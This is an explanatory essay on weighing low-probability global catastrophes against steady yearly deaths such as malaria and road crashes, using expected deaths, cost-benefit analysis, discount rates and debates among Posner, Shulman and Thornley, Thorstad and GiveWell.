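# Weighing low-probability future catastrophes against deaths happening every year

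## How rare catastrophes and yearly deaths are put on one scale

Malaria, tuberculosis and road crashes each kill between half a million and 1.2 million people a year, and next year's number will probably be close to this year's. Pandemics, asteroid impacts, nuclear war and catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence kill few people or nobody in most years, but a single one might kill millions or billions. Governments and charities have limited money to spend on both kinds of harm, so they need some way to compare published yearly death tolls with deaths that may never happen. The usual way is to convert the rare catastrophe's possible deaths into a yearly average and compare that with the yearly deaths from ordinary causes.

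A table in the National Research Council's *Risk Analysis* (2010) puts eight causes of death on one scale. The Council advises the US government on science, and *Risk Analysis* is the second chapter of *Defending Planet Earth*, its report on how to find dangerous asteroids and what to do about them.

| Cause | Expected deaths per year, worldwide | What the number rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Shark attacks | 3–7 | Reported deaths |
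| Asteroids | 91 | A model |
| Earthquakes | 36,000 | Reported deaths |
| Malaria | 1,000,000 | Deaths attributed to the cause |
| Traffic accidents | 1,200,000 | Reported deaths |
| Air pollution | 2,000,000 | Deaths attributed to the cause |
| HIV/AIDS | 2,100,000 | Reported deaths |
| Tobacco | 5,000,000 | Deaths attributed to the cause |

By this measure, asteroids kill more people than sharks do, but only about one person for every 11,000 who die of malaria. Yet according to *Competing Catastrophes*, a Scientific American article about the report, nobody had ever verified a human death from an asteroid strike.

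The report's committee explained in a note under the table that the rows were different kinds of number. For sharks, earthquakes, traffic and HIV/AIDS, it used past reports of individual deaths, allowed for incomplete reporting, and assumed that the death rate would stay about the same. For malaria and tobacco, it relied on plausible judgements about what had killed people, which it considered far less reliable, case by case, than the shark figures. The asteroid figure comes from a model by Alan Harris of the Space Science Institute, not from recorded deaths. The committee expected the real toll to be "zero most years, sizable in a relatively few years" and enormous in a handful of years out of a billion.

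The figure of 91 is an average over many thousands of uneventful years and one catastrophic year, not a forecast for any particular year. The committee called it "actuarial", a term from insurance, and defended it as an objective way to compare risks that play out on very different time scales, as long as the comparison only needed to be accurate to within a factor of ten.

### The row that the committee took out

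The draft table had a ninth row for climate change, with an estimate of 150,000 deaths a year from the World Health Organization (WHO). The steering committee removed it. Mark Boslough, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories who sat on one of the report's panels, objected, and the Council printed his dissent as an appendix. In *Minority Opinion*, Boslough (2010) wrote that the committee removed the row because it feared a debate on climate change would distract from asteroids and believed climate numbers were irrelevant to the asteroid threat. The note under the published table gives a different reason, that no reliable estimate was available.

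Boslough thought political controversy was no reason to delete data, and he had an even better argument that the data were relevant. About half of the 91 deaths come from impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe, and such an impact would kill most of its victims by changing the climate. He told Scientific American that these victims' death certificates "would not say, 'killed by impact.'" These people would die of starvation, exposure or violence after harvests and governments had failed.

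Other members disagreed. Irwin Shapiro, who chaired the steering committee, told the magazine he had worried about combining unlike figures, because some rows rested on real statistics and others on assumptions, a few of them shaky. Michael A'Hearn, a panel member, would have cut the table further and kept only discrete events with identifiable, individual deaths. Applied strictly, his rule would also remove at least half of the asteroid row.

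Boslough seems right that the climate row was no shakier than the asteroid row. But the climate figure of 150,000 deaths a year covers only the everyday part of the risk, while the asteroid figure of 91 covers the whole risk. The epidemiologist Tony McMichael, who made the climate estimate for WHO, counted deaths already happening in 2000 from malaria, malnutrition, diarrhoea and floods that he could reasonably attribute to climate change. He left out any chance of a sudden global catastrophe, whereas such catastrophes account for about half of the asteroid figure.

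Boslough called 150,000 a lower bound, and 91 an upper bound because Harris had assumed that an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across could cause a global catastrophe when the best estimate was 3 kilometres. He also compared the chances of the two catastrophes. The chance that an undiscovered asteroid above the smaller size would hit Earth before 2100 was 0.0005%, while the chance of a climate catastrophe exceeded 20% if 4°C of warming was enough to cause one, making the climate catastrophe 40,000 times more likely. If it takes 8°C, the chance of a climate catastrophe falls to 2%. The ratio therefore changes tenfold depending on what counts as a catastrophe, a choice that counting road deaths doesn't require.

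### The yearly tolls now

Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to the WHO estimate in *WHO celebrates progress against malaria, but warns that hurdles remain*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The 2010 table listed a million. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026), close to the table's 1.2 million. The 21% is the fall in deaths per head of population since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, according to *WHO new data*, a notice from the road safety charity iRAP. The 2010 table did not include tuberculosis, which killed about 1.13 million people in 2025, down from 1.74 million in 2015, according to Shetty's *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (2026).

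Causes like these make up steady mortality, meaning deaths that can be counted and whose yearly toll changes little. The counts are approximate. In March 2026, WHO's fact sheet *Tuberculosis* (2026) listed 1.23 million deaths for 2024. By November, WHO had lowered that figure to 1.18 million. The correction of about 50,000 deaths is larger than the figure in the earthquake row and about 550 times the figure in the asteroid row. It is still only 4%, and nobody can estimate the toll of a future pandemic that precisely.

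The yearly tolls would also be higher without a great deal of spending. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) credits newer bed nets, vaccines and other tools with helping to prevent about a million malaria deaths in 2024. If the money stopped, yearly malaria deaths would soon rise above the 610,000 in the table.

### The measures

Expected annual deaths, also called actuarial deaths, are the unit of the 2010 table. To calculate them, an analyst lists the events that might happen, multiplies the yearly probability of each (p) by the deaths it would cause (D), and adds up the results:

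expected annual deaths = p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + p₃D₃ + …

Suppose a valley below a dam has a one-in-ten chance each year of a flood that kills 20 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dam failure that kills 30,000. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives 2 expected deaths a year from floods and 30 from dam failure, or 32 in total.

Cost per death averted is the money spent divided by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent. Suppose that warning sirens cost the valley $100,000 a year and halve the deaths from floods, which averts one expected death a year at $100,000. Reinforcing the dam costs $3 million a year and halves its chance of failing, which averts 15 expected deaths a year at $200,000 each. The sirens avert each death for half as much money, even though the dam is by far the larger danger. A table of death tolls doesn't show this difference because it leaves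 out tractability, meaning how much a given amount of spending reduces a risk.

This measure differs from spending per death, though the two are easily confused. The world spent $6.6 billion on tuberculosis in 2025, according to the WHO figure that Shetty reported, or about $5,800 for each person who died of it. The cost of preventing one more death could be much lower or much higher.

A count of deaths treats a death at four the same as a death at ninety, so health economists often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one lost year of healthy life. The death of somebody with 40 years left to live counts as 40 DALYs. Living for ten years with an injury that has a severity weight of 0.2, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death, counts as 2. Switching from deaths to DALYs can change a ranking. Malaria mostly kills young children, so the average malaria death takes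 away more years of life than the average death in a catastrophe that kills people of all ages at the same rate.

To judge whether a programme is worth its price, governments need more than its cost per death averted or per DALY. They use cost-benefit analysis, which measures both costs and benefits in money. This requires a value of a statistical life, the sum they count as the benefit of preventing one expected death. Economists usually infer it from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to eliminate a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. At that value, the benefits of both the sirens and the dam works easily exceed their costs.

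The valley also has a heavy-tailed risk, meaning that the rare largest events account for much or most of the total harm. Dam failure accounts for 30 of the 32 expected deaths, though a person who lives there for 80 years has more than a 90% chance of never seeing the dam fail. Statisticians use a single number, the tail exponent, to describe how slowly the probability falls as events get larger. It is hard to estimate when there are few large events.

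A risk is non-stationary if its yearly probability or severity changes over time, which makes past frequency a poor guide. Nuclear war is the clearest example, because nobody could have fought one before 1945, so the earlier centuries without one are no evidence about the chance of one now. Death tolls from steady causes change too. Tuberculosis deaths, for example, have fallen since 2015. But analysts get new figures for these causes every year and can correct their estimates.

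### A 1% chance every year

If a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening in any given year and would kill 50 million people, its expected annual deaths are 0.01 × 50,000,000 = 500,000. This is somewhat fewer than malaria now kills each year and far more than earthquakes do.

An analyst might try to check the 500,000 against 50 years of good records. The chance of getting through one year without the pandemic is 0.99. If that probability stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of getting through all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. So there is about a 60% chance that the records contain no such pandemic, in which case averaging them would give an estimate of zero deaths a year.

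The other possible records are misleading too. The chance of exactly one pandemic in the 50 years is 31%, and the average would then be a million deaths a year, twice the true figure. In the remaining 9% of cases there are two or more pandemics and the average is at least four times too high, so no 50-year record can give the right answer. For road deaths, by contrast, one year's count is a decent estimate of the next year's.

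A longer record would help, but with a 1% chance each year, it takes about 300 years for the chance of a record with no catastrophe to drop to 5%. Population, travel and medicine change so much over 300 years that the yearly chance is unlikely to have stayed at 1%.

Nor does an empty record do much to separate one probability from another.

| Yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 50 million | Expected annual deaths | Chance that a 50-year record has none |
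|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250,000 | 77.8% |
| 1% | 500,000 | 60.5% |
| 2% | 1,000,000 | 36.4% |

If the analyst initially considers these three probabilities equally plausible, the average of the three tolls is about 583,000 expected deaths a year. After 50 years without a single death from the catastrophe, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) shifts some weight towards the lower figures, and the estimate drops to about 493,000, a fall of less than a sixth. Quiet decades are therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is impossible, and somebody who overestimates its probability can go on doing so for a lifetime without being proved wrong.

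A funder who pays to prevent malaria deaths can check within a few years whether fewer people are dying, but one who pays to make a pandemic less likely will most likely never see any difference, even if the money averts just as many expected deaths. People disagree about how much that should count. Some say it should not count at all, and that a funder should spend wherever a given sum averts the most expected deaths. Others would put present deaths first, because they think people dying now of causes that existing treatments can prevent have a stronger claim than people who might die in an event that may never come. Still others distrust averages where one event could kill billions or end humanity, and would spend first to guard against the worst outcomes.

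## The case for comparing expected deaths and funding whatever averts most

People who hold this position think that a death is equally bad whether a mosquito or an asteroid causes it, and that a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand people is worth as much as saving one person for certain. They conclude that money should go wherever each dollar reduces expected deaths the most.

The best argument for comparing expected deaths is that ordinary health programmes also deal in probabilities. Nobody who pays for a bed net knows whether it will save a child, and most nets protect children who would have survived anyway. Malaria charities can count on saving lives only because they hand out so many nets. A donor who accepts those odds is already paying for small cuts in many people's chance of dying, and asteroid surveys and vaccine research offer the same kind of benefit. A catastrophe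 programme may never visibly save anybody, but that matters mainly to the people measuring its results. To somebody at risk, a 1-in-10,000 cut in the chance of dying is worth the same whichever danger is reduced.

### Posner and Matheny

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge who also wrote on economics, was among the first to apply this reasoning to catastrophes. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) supposed that a tsunami like the one in the Indian Ocean in 2004 killed 250,000 people once a century, an average of 2,500 a year. He thought that sirens, telephone warnings and teaching people to spot the signs would probably have cost less than losses on that scale. Moving people away from the coast would save even more lives, but he expected it to cost too much in most places, because a government has to weigh each year's cost against 2,500 deaths, not 250,000.

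His book *Catastrophe* (2004) dealt with asteroids, bioterrorism, climate change and a hypothetical particle-accelerator accident that would destroy the Earth. Since the probabilities were so uncertain, Posner ran the calculation backwards, a method he called inverse cost-benefit analysis:

implied yearly probability = yearly spending ÷ loss if the catastrophe happens

If the best estimate of a catastrophe's probability is far above the probability implied by government spending, the government is spending too little. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, worked through the asteroid example. An asteroid two kilometres across might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3,000 trillion at $2 million a life. Spending on asteroids was about $4 million a year, which implies an annual probability of 1 in 750 million. The estimated probability was 1 in 250,000 a year, 3,000 times higher.

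Posner's result for a ten-kilometre asteroid was stranger, because he valued the loss of everyone on Earth at a fifth of the loss of a quarter of them. He had cut the value of a life to $50,000 for risks below one in a million, so the deaths of all 6 billion people came to $600 trillion, even after he doubled the figure to allow for future lives. Parson found the reasons for the cut unpersuasive, but noted that undoing it would only strengthen Posner's case for spending more.

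Parson's more serious objection was that the formula ignores tractability. If nothing can make a catastrophe less likely, the right amount to spend on preventing it is zero, however large the loss. Suppose the probability P falls as spending E rises, according to P = k ÷ E^a, where k is a constant and a measures how effective the spending is. The best budget is then a × P × L, where L is the loss, whereas Posner's formula implies P × L. If 10% more spending lowers the probability by about 1%, a is 0.1 and the right budget is a tenth of Posner's. Posner's conclusion on asteroids still holds after this correction, because the gap there is 3,000-fold.

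Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated what asteroid defence would cost per year of life saved. He supposed that $20 billion would halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million, and that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with 10 billion people alive at a time. Extinction would then destroy 16 quadrillion years of life, and the programme would save an expected 8 billion years of life at $2.50 each. Nearly all of that benefit goes to people not yet born. But Matheny also cited an estimate that the values ordinarily placed on a life would justify spending up to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only one more generation to live.

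### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, build their whole case on people alive now. They argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They use the ordinary rule of cost-benefit analysis, under which a programme passes if

risk reduction × people protected × value of a statistical life > cost

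Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their main probabilities from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. For the next century, Ord estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one of these is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. That gives more than 9 million expected deaths a year, about three times the current toll of malaria, tuberculosis and road crashes combined. Ord's probabilities are judgements, since no such event has ever happened, but Shulman and Thornley also cite surveys and forecasts that point to substantial risks.

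Their package of precautions includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit to Americans, using a discount rate, the percentage by which analysts reduce the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed.

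1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion.

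The package passes, with a benefit about 1.6 times its cost. Americans who are already alive would gain roughly 80% of the years of life saved, and their share alone is worth $517 billion.

### Which numbers drive the result

The table changes the inputs to this calculation and leaves the cost at $400 billion.

| Change | Benefit, $ billion | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 1.6 |
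| Discount rate of 3% | 945 | 2.4 |
| $11.8 million a life, the Department's main figure for 2021 | 1,089 | 2.7 |
| Risk reduction of 0.5 points | 3,230 | 8.1 |
| All three changes above | 8,050 | 20 |
| Risk reduction of 0.05 points | 323 | 0.8 |
| Risk reduction of 0.01 points | 65 | 0.2 |

The discount rate and the value of a life each change the benefit by less than a factor of two here, but the risk reduction could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.062 points, or one catastrophe prevented in 1,600 tries. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 points by asking the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This makes the estimate easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. Baruch Fischhoff reviewed Posner's *Catastrophe*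 in *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He thought the weakest point in Posner's argument was that nobody knows how big these risks are, and it is still the weakest point twenty years later.

The size of the starting risk also matters, though the four steps leave it out. If the risk is 1.85% a decade, the package has to remove only about a twentieth of it to lower it by 0.1 percentage points. If Ord's probabilities are ten times too high, the package has to remove more than half. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate, which would mean removing over a quarter of the risk even on Ord's figures.

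A package can also pass while most of the money in it is wasted. Of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley list, about $300 billion is for biological threats, with up to $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI. If the nuclear and AI measures achieved the full 0.1 points by themselves, the package would pass even if the other $300 billion did nothing. Parson's objection to Posner also applies here, since each measure should be worth its own cost.

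Shulman and Thornley can answer this for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics about that bad have occurred roughly once a century, which implies about a 1% chance each year. Lowering that chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost, even without counting any event that kills 5 billion people. This argument is much stronger than the one about 5 billion deaths because it is based on something that has happened, but it still needs evidence that the measures would cut the risk by a fifth.

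### Official guidance

The Green Book, the UK government's guidance on appraisal, includes an allowance for catastrophe in its discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a standard rate of 3.5% a year, made up of 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people expect to be richer later, and 1% for "catastrophic risk". The 1% covers unpredictable disruptions, such as natural disasters unrelated to the project, and includes a small premium because benefits tend to rise and fall with incomes. This allowance makes later benefits count for less, and HM Treasury explained when it set up a review of the rate that a higher allowance favours near-term consumption. Analysts must separately estimate the benefit of preventing a disaster, because the allowance does not measure it.

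The 1% is not a forecast either. If society had a 1% chance of ending each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, found that the allowance combined existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence without specifying how much each contributed. It recommended a standard discount rate of 3%, but only 1.5% for "social insurance" such as pandemic preparedness, because these programmes do the most good when society is worst off.

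HM Treasury's February guidance discounts health benefits at 1.5% a year, so a life saved in 20 years counts 26% less than a life saved now. Freeman and Groom propose that analysts convert health into money before discounting, and they consider 2% yearly growth in the value of health an acceptable default. A life saved by pandemic preparedness in 20 years would then count about 10% more than one saved now. Their report was advice and did not itself change the guidance.

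US guidance has moved the other way. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget rewrote Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the new version set a default discount rate of 2%, falling to 1.1% for distant effects, and dropped the old rate of 7%. It also recommended a global view when deciding how widely to count effects, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The Office withdrew this version in early 2025 and returned to the 2003 one, which used rates of 3% and 7%. That April its director restored the 1992 version of the matching guidance for federal programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). In September the Environmental Protection Agency made a similar change to the instructions for one of its air pollution tools, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have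 Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

The 7% discount rate that Shulman and Thornley chose as a harsh test is again one of the official rates. At 2%, their $646 billion would be about $1,040 billion.

### Adding future generations

Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lived 100 years, there would be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

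Most of the estimated value of Matheny's asteroid programme comes from counting people not yet born. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a forum post, counts only the 7.6 billion people then alive, who had an average of 32.5 years left, or 247 billion years in total. On that count, the programme would save about 124,000 years of life at about $160,000 each, compared with $2.50 each when future generations are included. The true cost would be higher, because many of these people will die of other causes before the century ends. The estimated benefit can reach almost any size if one assumes a long enough future and a large enough population. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a post by someone who had come to doubt such conclusions, gives an illustrative figure of 3.04 × 10^39 lives saved per dollar.

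Shulman and Thornley reject this argument as a basis for government policy because it would give governments reason to cut pensions and medical care for minuscule reductions in the risk of extinction, which most voters would not accept. They would instead have governments spend what citizens are willing to give for the far future. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, which they think is enough for extensive refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. They also expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on concern for future generations, because the most effective precautions already pass a cost-benefit test.

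Discounting makes a modest difference to their own calculation, since even 7% a year only halves a benefit ten years away, but it removes nearly all the value of the far future. At a constant 3%, one life today counts for about as much as 7 trillion lives a thousand years from now. An endless future in which every year is as good as this one is worth only 33 years of the present at 3%, or 67 at 1.5%. The far future still counts for little if the rate falls over time. Under HM Treasury's schedule for very long projects, which starts at 3% and ends at 0.86%, everything after the first 300 years counts for about as much as five months of the present.

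There are good reasons not to discount lives like this. Future people may be richer, which makes an extra pound worth less to them but doesn't make their lives worth less, and HM Treasury leaves this wealth effect out of its discount rate for health. Impatience is also hard to defend as a reason to discount when the people waiting and the people dying belong to different generations. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, rejected it for large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present, and HM Treasury has analysts repeat their calculations without it for projects longer than 50 years. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, starts from a discount rate of zero for a similar reason. But even somebody who cares equally about everyone still has one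 reason to discount future lives, because humanity may go extinct before these people are born.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad built an argument on this possibility in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected number of centuries it gets, counting this one, is 1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …, which adds up to 1/r. Lowering this century's risk by an amount d is therefore worth d/r centuries. The table shows what a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would gain if each century contained 10 billion lives.

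| Risk of extinction in every century | Expected centuries if humanity survives this one | Lives gained by cutting this century's risk by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 6 | 60 million |
| 1% | 100 | 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 billion |

Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six. High risk is a weaker reason to spend more on reducing it than people often suggest if the risk stays high, because humanity would then probably die out in a later century even if it survived this one. If the risk is r in every century, humanity can expect about 1/r more centuries after surviving this one, so removing all of this century's risk would gain only r × 1/r, or one century's worth of value, whatever r is.

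Thorstad pointed out in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a change in the chance that humanity survives for the whole billion years. For humanity to have even that tiny chance of lasting so long, the risk of extinction must average less than about 2 in a million per century. An intervention that achieved this would have to make humanity extraordinarily safe for a billion years, so the change is much larger than it sounds. Thorstad also objected that such estimates assume a large future population, when the population might shrink. It might also grow far beyond 10 billion if people settle other planets, so this objection is weaker.

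The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high. Ord thinks humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period because it gained the power to destroy itself before learning to use that power safely. If the risk is one in six this century and one in a million in every later one, surviving this century brings a million expected centuries. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points then gains 10 trillion lives, compared with 60 million if the risk stays at one in six. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall quickly and very far. If it stays at one in six for another ten centuries before it drops, the value of surviving this century falls by 84%. If it stays there for fifty, surviving this century brings only about 116 expected centuries.

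Another reply is that some precautions, such as a treaty or a safer technology, might lower the risk in many centuries, which is worth more than lowering it once. And 60 million lives is still twelve times the 5 million that cutting Shulman and Thornley's risk by 0.1 percentage points would save among people alive now. However, extinction is rarer than the catastrophes they count, and an equally large cut in its risk would be harder to achieve.

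Thorstad's arithmetic is right, and his opponents' best reply is a forecast of how dangerous the world will be thousands of years from now. Nobody has much evidence for such a forecast, so the astronomical figures deserve little trust as a guide to spending. This does not affect Shulman and Thornley's main argument, which does not depend on benefits to later generations.

### A lower bar than the best charities

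Their package would save American lives at about $2.2 million each, so it easily passes a cost-benefit test that values a life at $7 million. That value reflects what Americans, who are rich by world standards, will pay for safety. A US agency can use it to judge whether its own citizens would want the package, but a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible has to ask whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

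Some standards used in American health care are stricter. If a year of healthy life is valued at $100,000, the package is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, a threshold that US researchers have often cited since the 1990s, it is worth about $206 billion, less than it costs. Shulman and Thornley argue that the lower threshold has no principled basis and is long out of date, and they believe many of their measures would still be worth more than they cost under it.

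The package is much more cost-effective if lives saved worldwide are counted. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 5 million lives at $80,000 each, and lowering it by 0.5 points would reduce the cost to $16,000 each. The best global health charities avert a death for roughly $5,000. To match them, the package would have to lower the risk by 1.6 points, almost nine-tenths of the 1.85 points implied by Ord's figures. The real gap is narrower, because charities could not spend $400 billion and still avert deaths at $5,000 each, and because the package would also prevent smaller disasters. Some individual measures might match the charities. The nuclear measures, which cost $10 billion, would do so if they lowered the risk by 0.04 points, or one chance in 2,500. Funding whatever averts the most deaths therefore requires comparing each measure separately with bed nets.

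## The case for putting present deaths first

Bed nets are a good benchmark because researchers have measured how many deaths they prevent. Nobody has done the same for a programme against engineered pandemics, and people who would put present deaths first think this difference should largely decide where the money goes. They think a funder who can save a child for a few thousand dollars, and can check afterwards whether it worked, should do that before paying for something that may achieve nothing, even if future deaths matter just as much.

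### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell, a US non-profit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, recommends four programmes. The figures below come from its *Our Top Charities*, and the costs per life saved are averages for grants from 2022 to 2024.

| Programme | Unit cost | Cost per life saved | GiveWell's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 | Very strong |
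| Seasonal malaria medicine | $7 per child | $4,000 | Exceptionally strong |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $146 per infant vaccinated | $4,500 | Exceptionally strong |
| Bed nets | $6 per net | $5,500 | Exceptionally strong |

The malaria programme gives young children preventive drugs once a month during the season when infections are most common. Researchers test drugs like these in randomised trials, in which they randomly choose which children get the drugs and then count malaria cases in both groups. Since the groups are otherwise alike, a large difference in cases is very probably due to the drugs.

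GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) uses such evidence to estimate the cost of saving a life in Nigeria. A monthly round costs $1.37 per child and the average child gets 4.4 rounds, so a season costs about $6. About 70% of malaria deaths happen in that season, and GiveWell estimates that the drugs prevent 46% of them, or 32% of the year's total. At its estimate of $3,000 per life, treating 500 children saves one life. This implies that malaria would otherwise kill about 6 in every 1,000 of these children each year, leaving aside GiveWell's other adjustments, such as whether somebody else would have paid.

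Any number in this chain could be wrong, but researchers can check each one, for example by counting how many children swallowed the pills and how many still got malaria. GiveWell (2026) has recommended more than $500 million in grants for this programme, which it has ranked among its top charities since 2016, and it is still gathering evidence on it. Vitamin A has the lowest cost per life of the four but also the lowest evidence rating, because results vary between studies, and GiveWell now calls that evidence "more complicated than it looks". Even among the best-studied charities, then, funders have to weigh a lower cost per life against weaker evidence.

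### Duty and fairness

There is also a moral case for this position. Most people think that somebody who sees a child drowning has a duty to wade in, even if it ruins a $1,000 suit. They would not accept the excuse that spending the $1,000 on medical research might save two lives if that number were a wild guess. A child in northern Nigeria at the start of the malaria season is in a similar position, except that the donor is further away and never learns the child's name.

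The case also rests on fairness. Malaria mostly kills young children in sub-Saharan Africa, in families that cannot easily pay for a $7 course of medicine. A global catastrophe would threaten everybody, including people in rich countries whose governments can afford to protect them. Many philosophers think a benefit counts for more when it goes to somebody who is worse off. Some critics also charge that pandemic budgets draw money away from endemic disease, which would make the poor pay for protecting everybody.

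How much difference extra weight for the poor makes depends on the costs. Malaria programmes already save lives more cheaply than Shulman and Thornley's package, so a funder would prefer them even without that weight. If some catastrophe measure saved lives at $2,500 each, a funder would have to count a malaria victim's life about twice as much as the average life to prefer a charity that costs $5,000 per life. Many people would accept that weight, but few would accept one of a hundred. A catastrophe would also kill poor people. In a worldwide famine, those who already struggle to buy food would probably die first.

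### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave a mathematical reason to prefer measured results. He was answering people who multiply several guesses together, admit that the result is rough, and act on it anyway because it is as likely to be too low as too high. Some had told him that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best, because with so much at stake any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

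Karnofsky replied that a funder also has a prior, meaning what they had reason to expect before seeing the estimate. He compared this to the beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate, which treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the average rating of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

For charities, he assumed that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve. Bayes' rule then gives

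adjusted estimate = (m ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

where m is the average of the prior, x is the new estimate, and s and e are the standard deviations of the prior and of the error. (About two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its average.) The larger the error, the less the estimate counts.

Suppose a funder has found that health programmes avert about 10 deaths per $100,000, with a standard deviation of 10. The table applies the formula to bed nets and to four imaginary catastrophe programmes.

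| Programme | Estimated deaths averted per $100,000 | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 20 | 3 | 19.2 |
| Catastrophe programme A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| Catastrophe programme B | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| Catastrophe programme C | 1,000 | 100 | 19.8 |
| Catastrophe programme D | 1,000 | 30 | 109 |

Programme A looks 50 times better than nets before the adjustment and about half as good after it. Programme B's estimated benefit is ten times A's before the adjustment but slightly lower than A's after it, because B's error is also ten times larger.

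*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, explains why the option with the highest estimate usually does less good than predicted, even when every estimate is unbiased. If ten programmes each avert exactly 10 deaths per $100,000 and the estimates have a standard error of 5, the best-looking one will appear to avert about 18 on average. If the standard error is 50, it will appear to avert about 87. A funder who picks the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick from the fields where people know least.

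Karnofsky's own example was a deworming charity. In 2010, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate more, had argued that the charity was an excellent choice even if it wasted 26% of its money, because a year of healthy life would still cost only $4.60. Later in 2011, GiveWell staff checked the published estimate behind this figure and found errors that made deworming look about 100 times more cost-effective than it was, a far larger difference than 26% waste would make. The staff could find the errors because the estimate rested on drug prices and infection rates, but they could not have checked a claim that a package of precautions lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

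### A prior that rules out the best projects

The weak point in this argument is the bell curve. With the prior in the table, the chance that any programme averts more than 100 deaths per $100,000 is less than one in a billion billion. Yet the campaign that eradicated smallpox exceeded that figure. It cost roughly $300 million, and the disease was killing about two million people a year in the 1960s, so even one year without smallpox means more than 600 deaths averted per $100,000.

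Toby Ord raised this objection in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He agreed that funders should adjust rough estimates, but thought the bell curve was the wrong prior for extreme cases. Karnofsky had said his method also works with a log-normal prior, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. Ord thought the log-normal was a useful approximation for health programmes but wrong at both ends, since some programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost.

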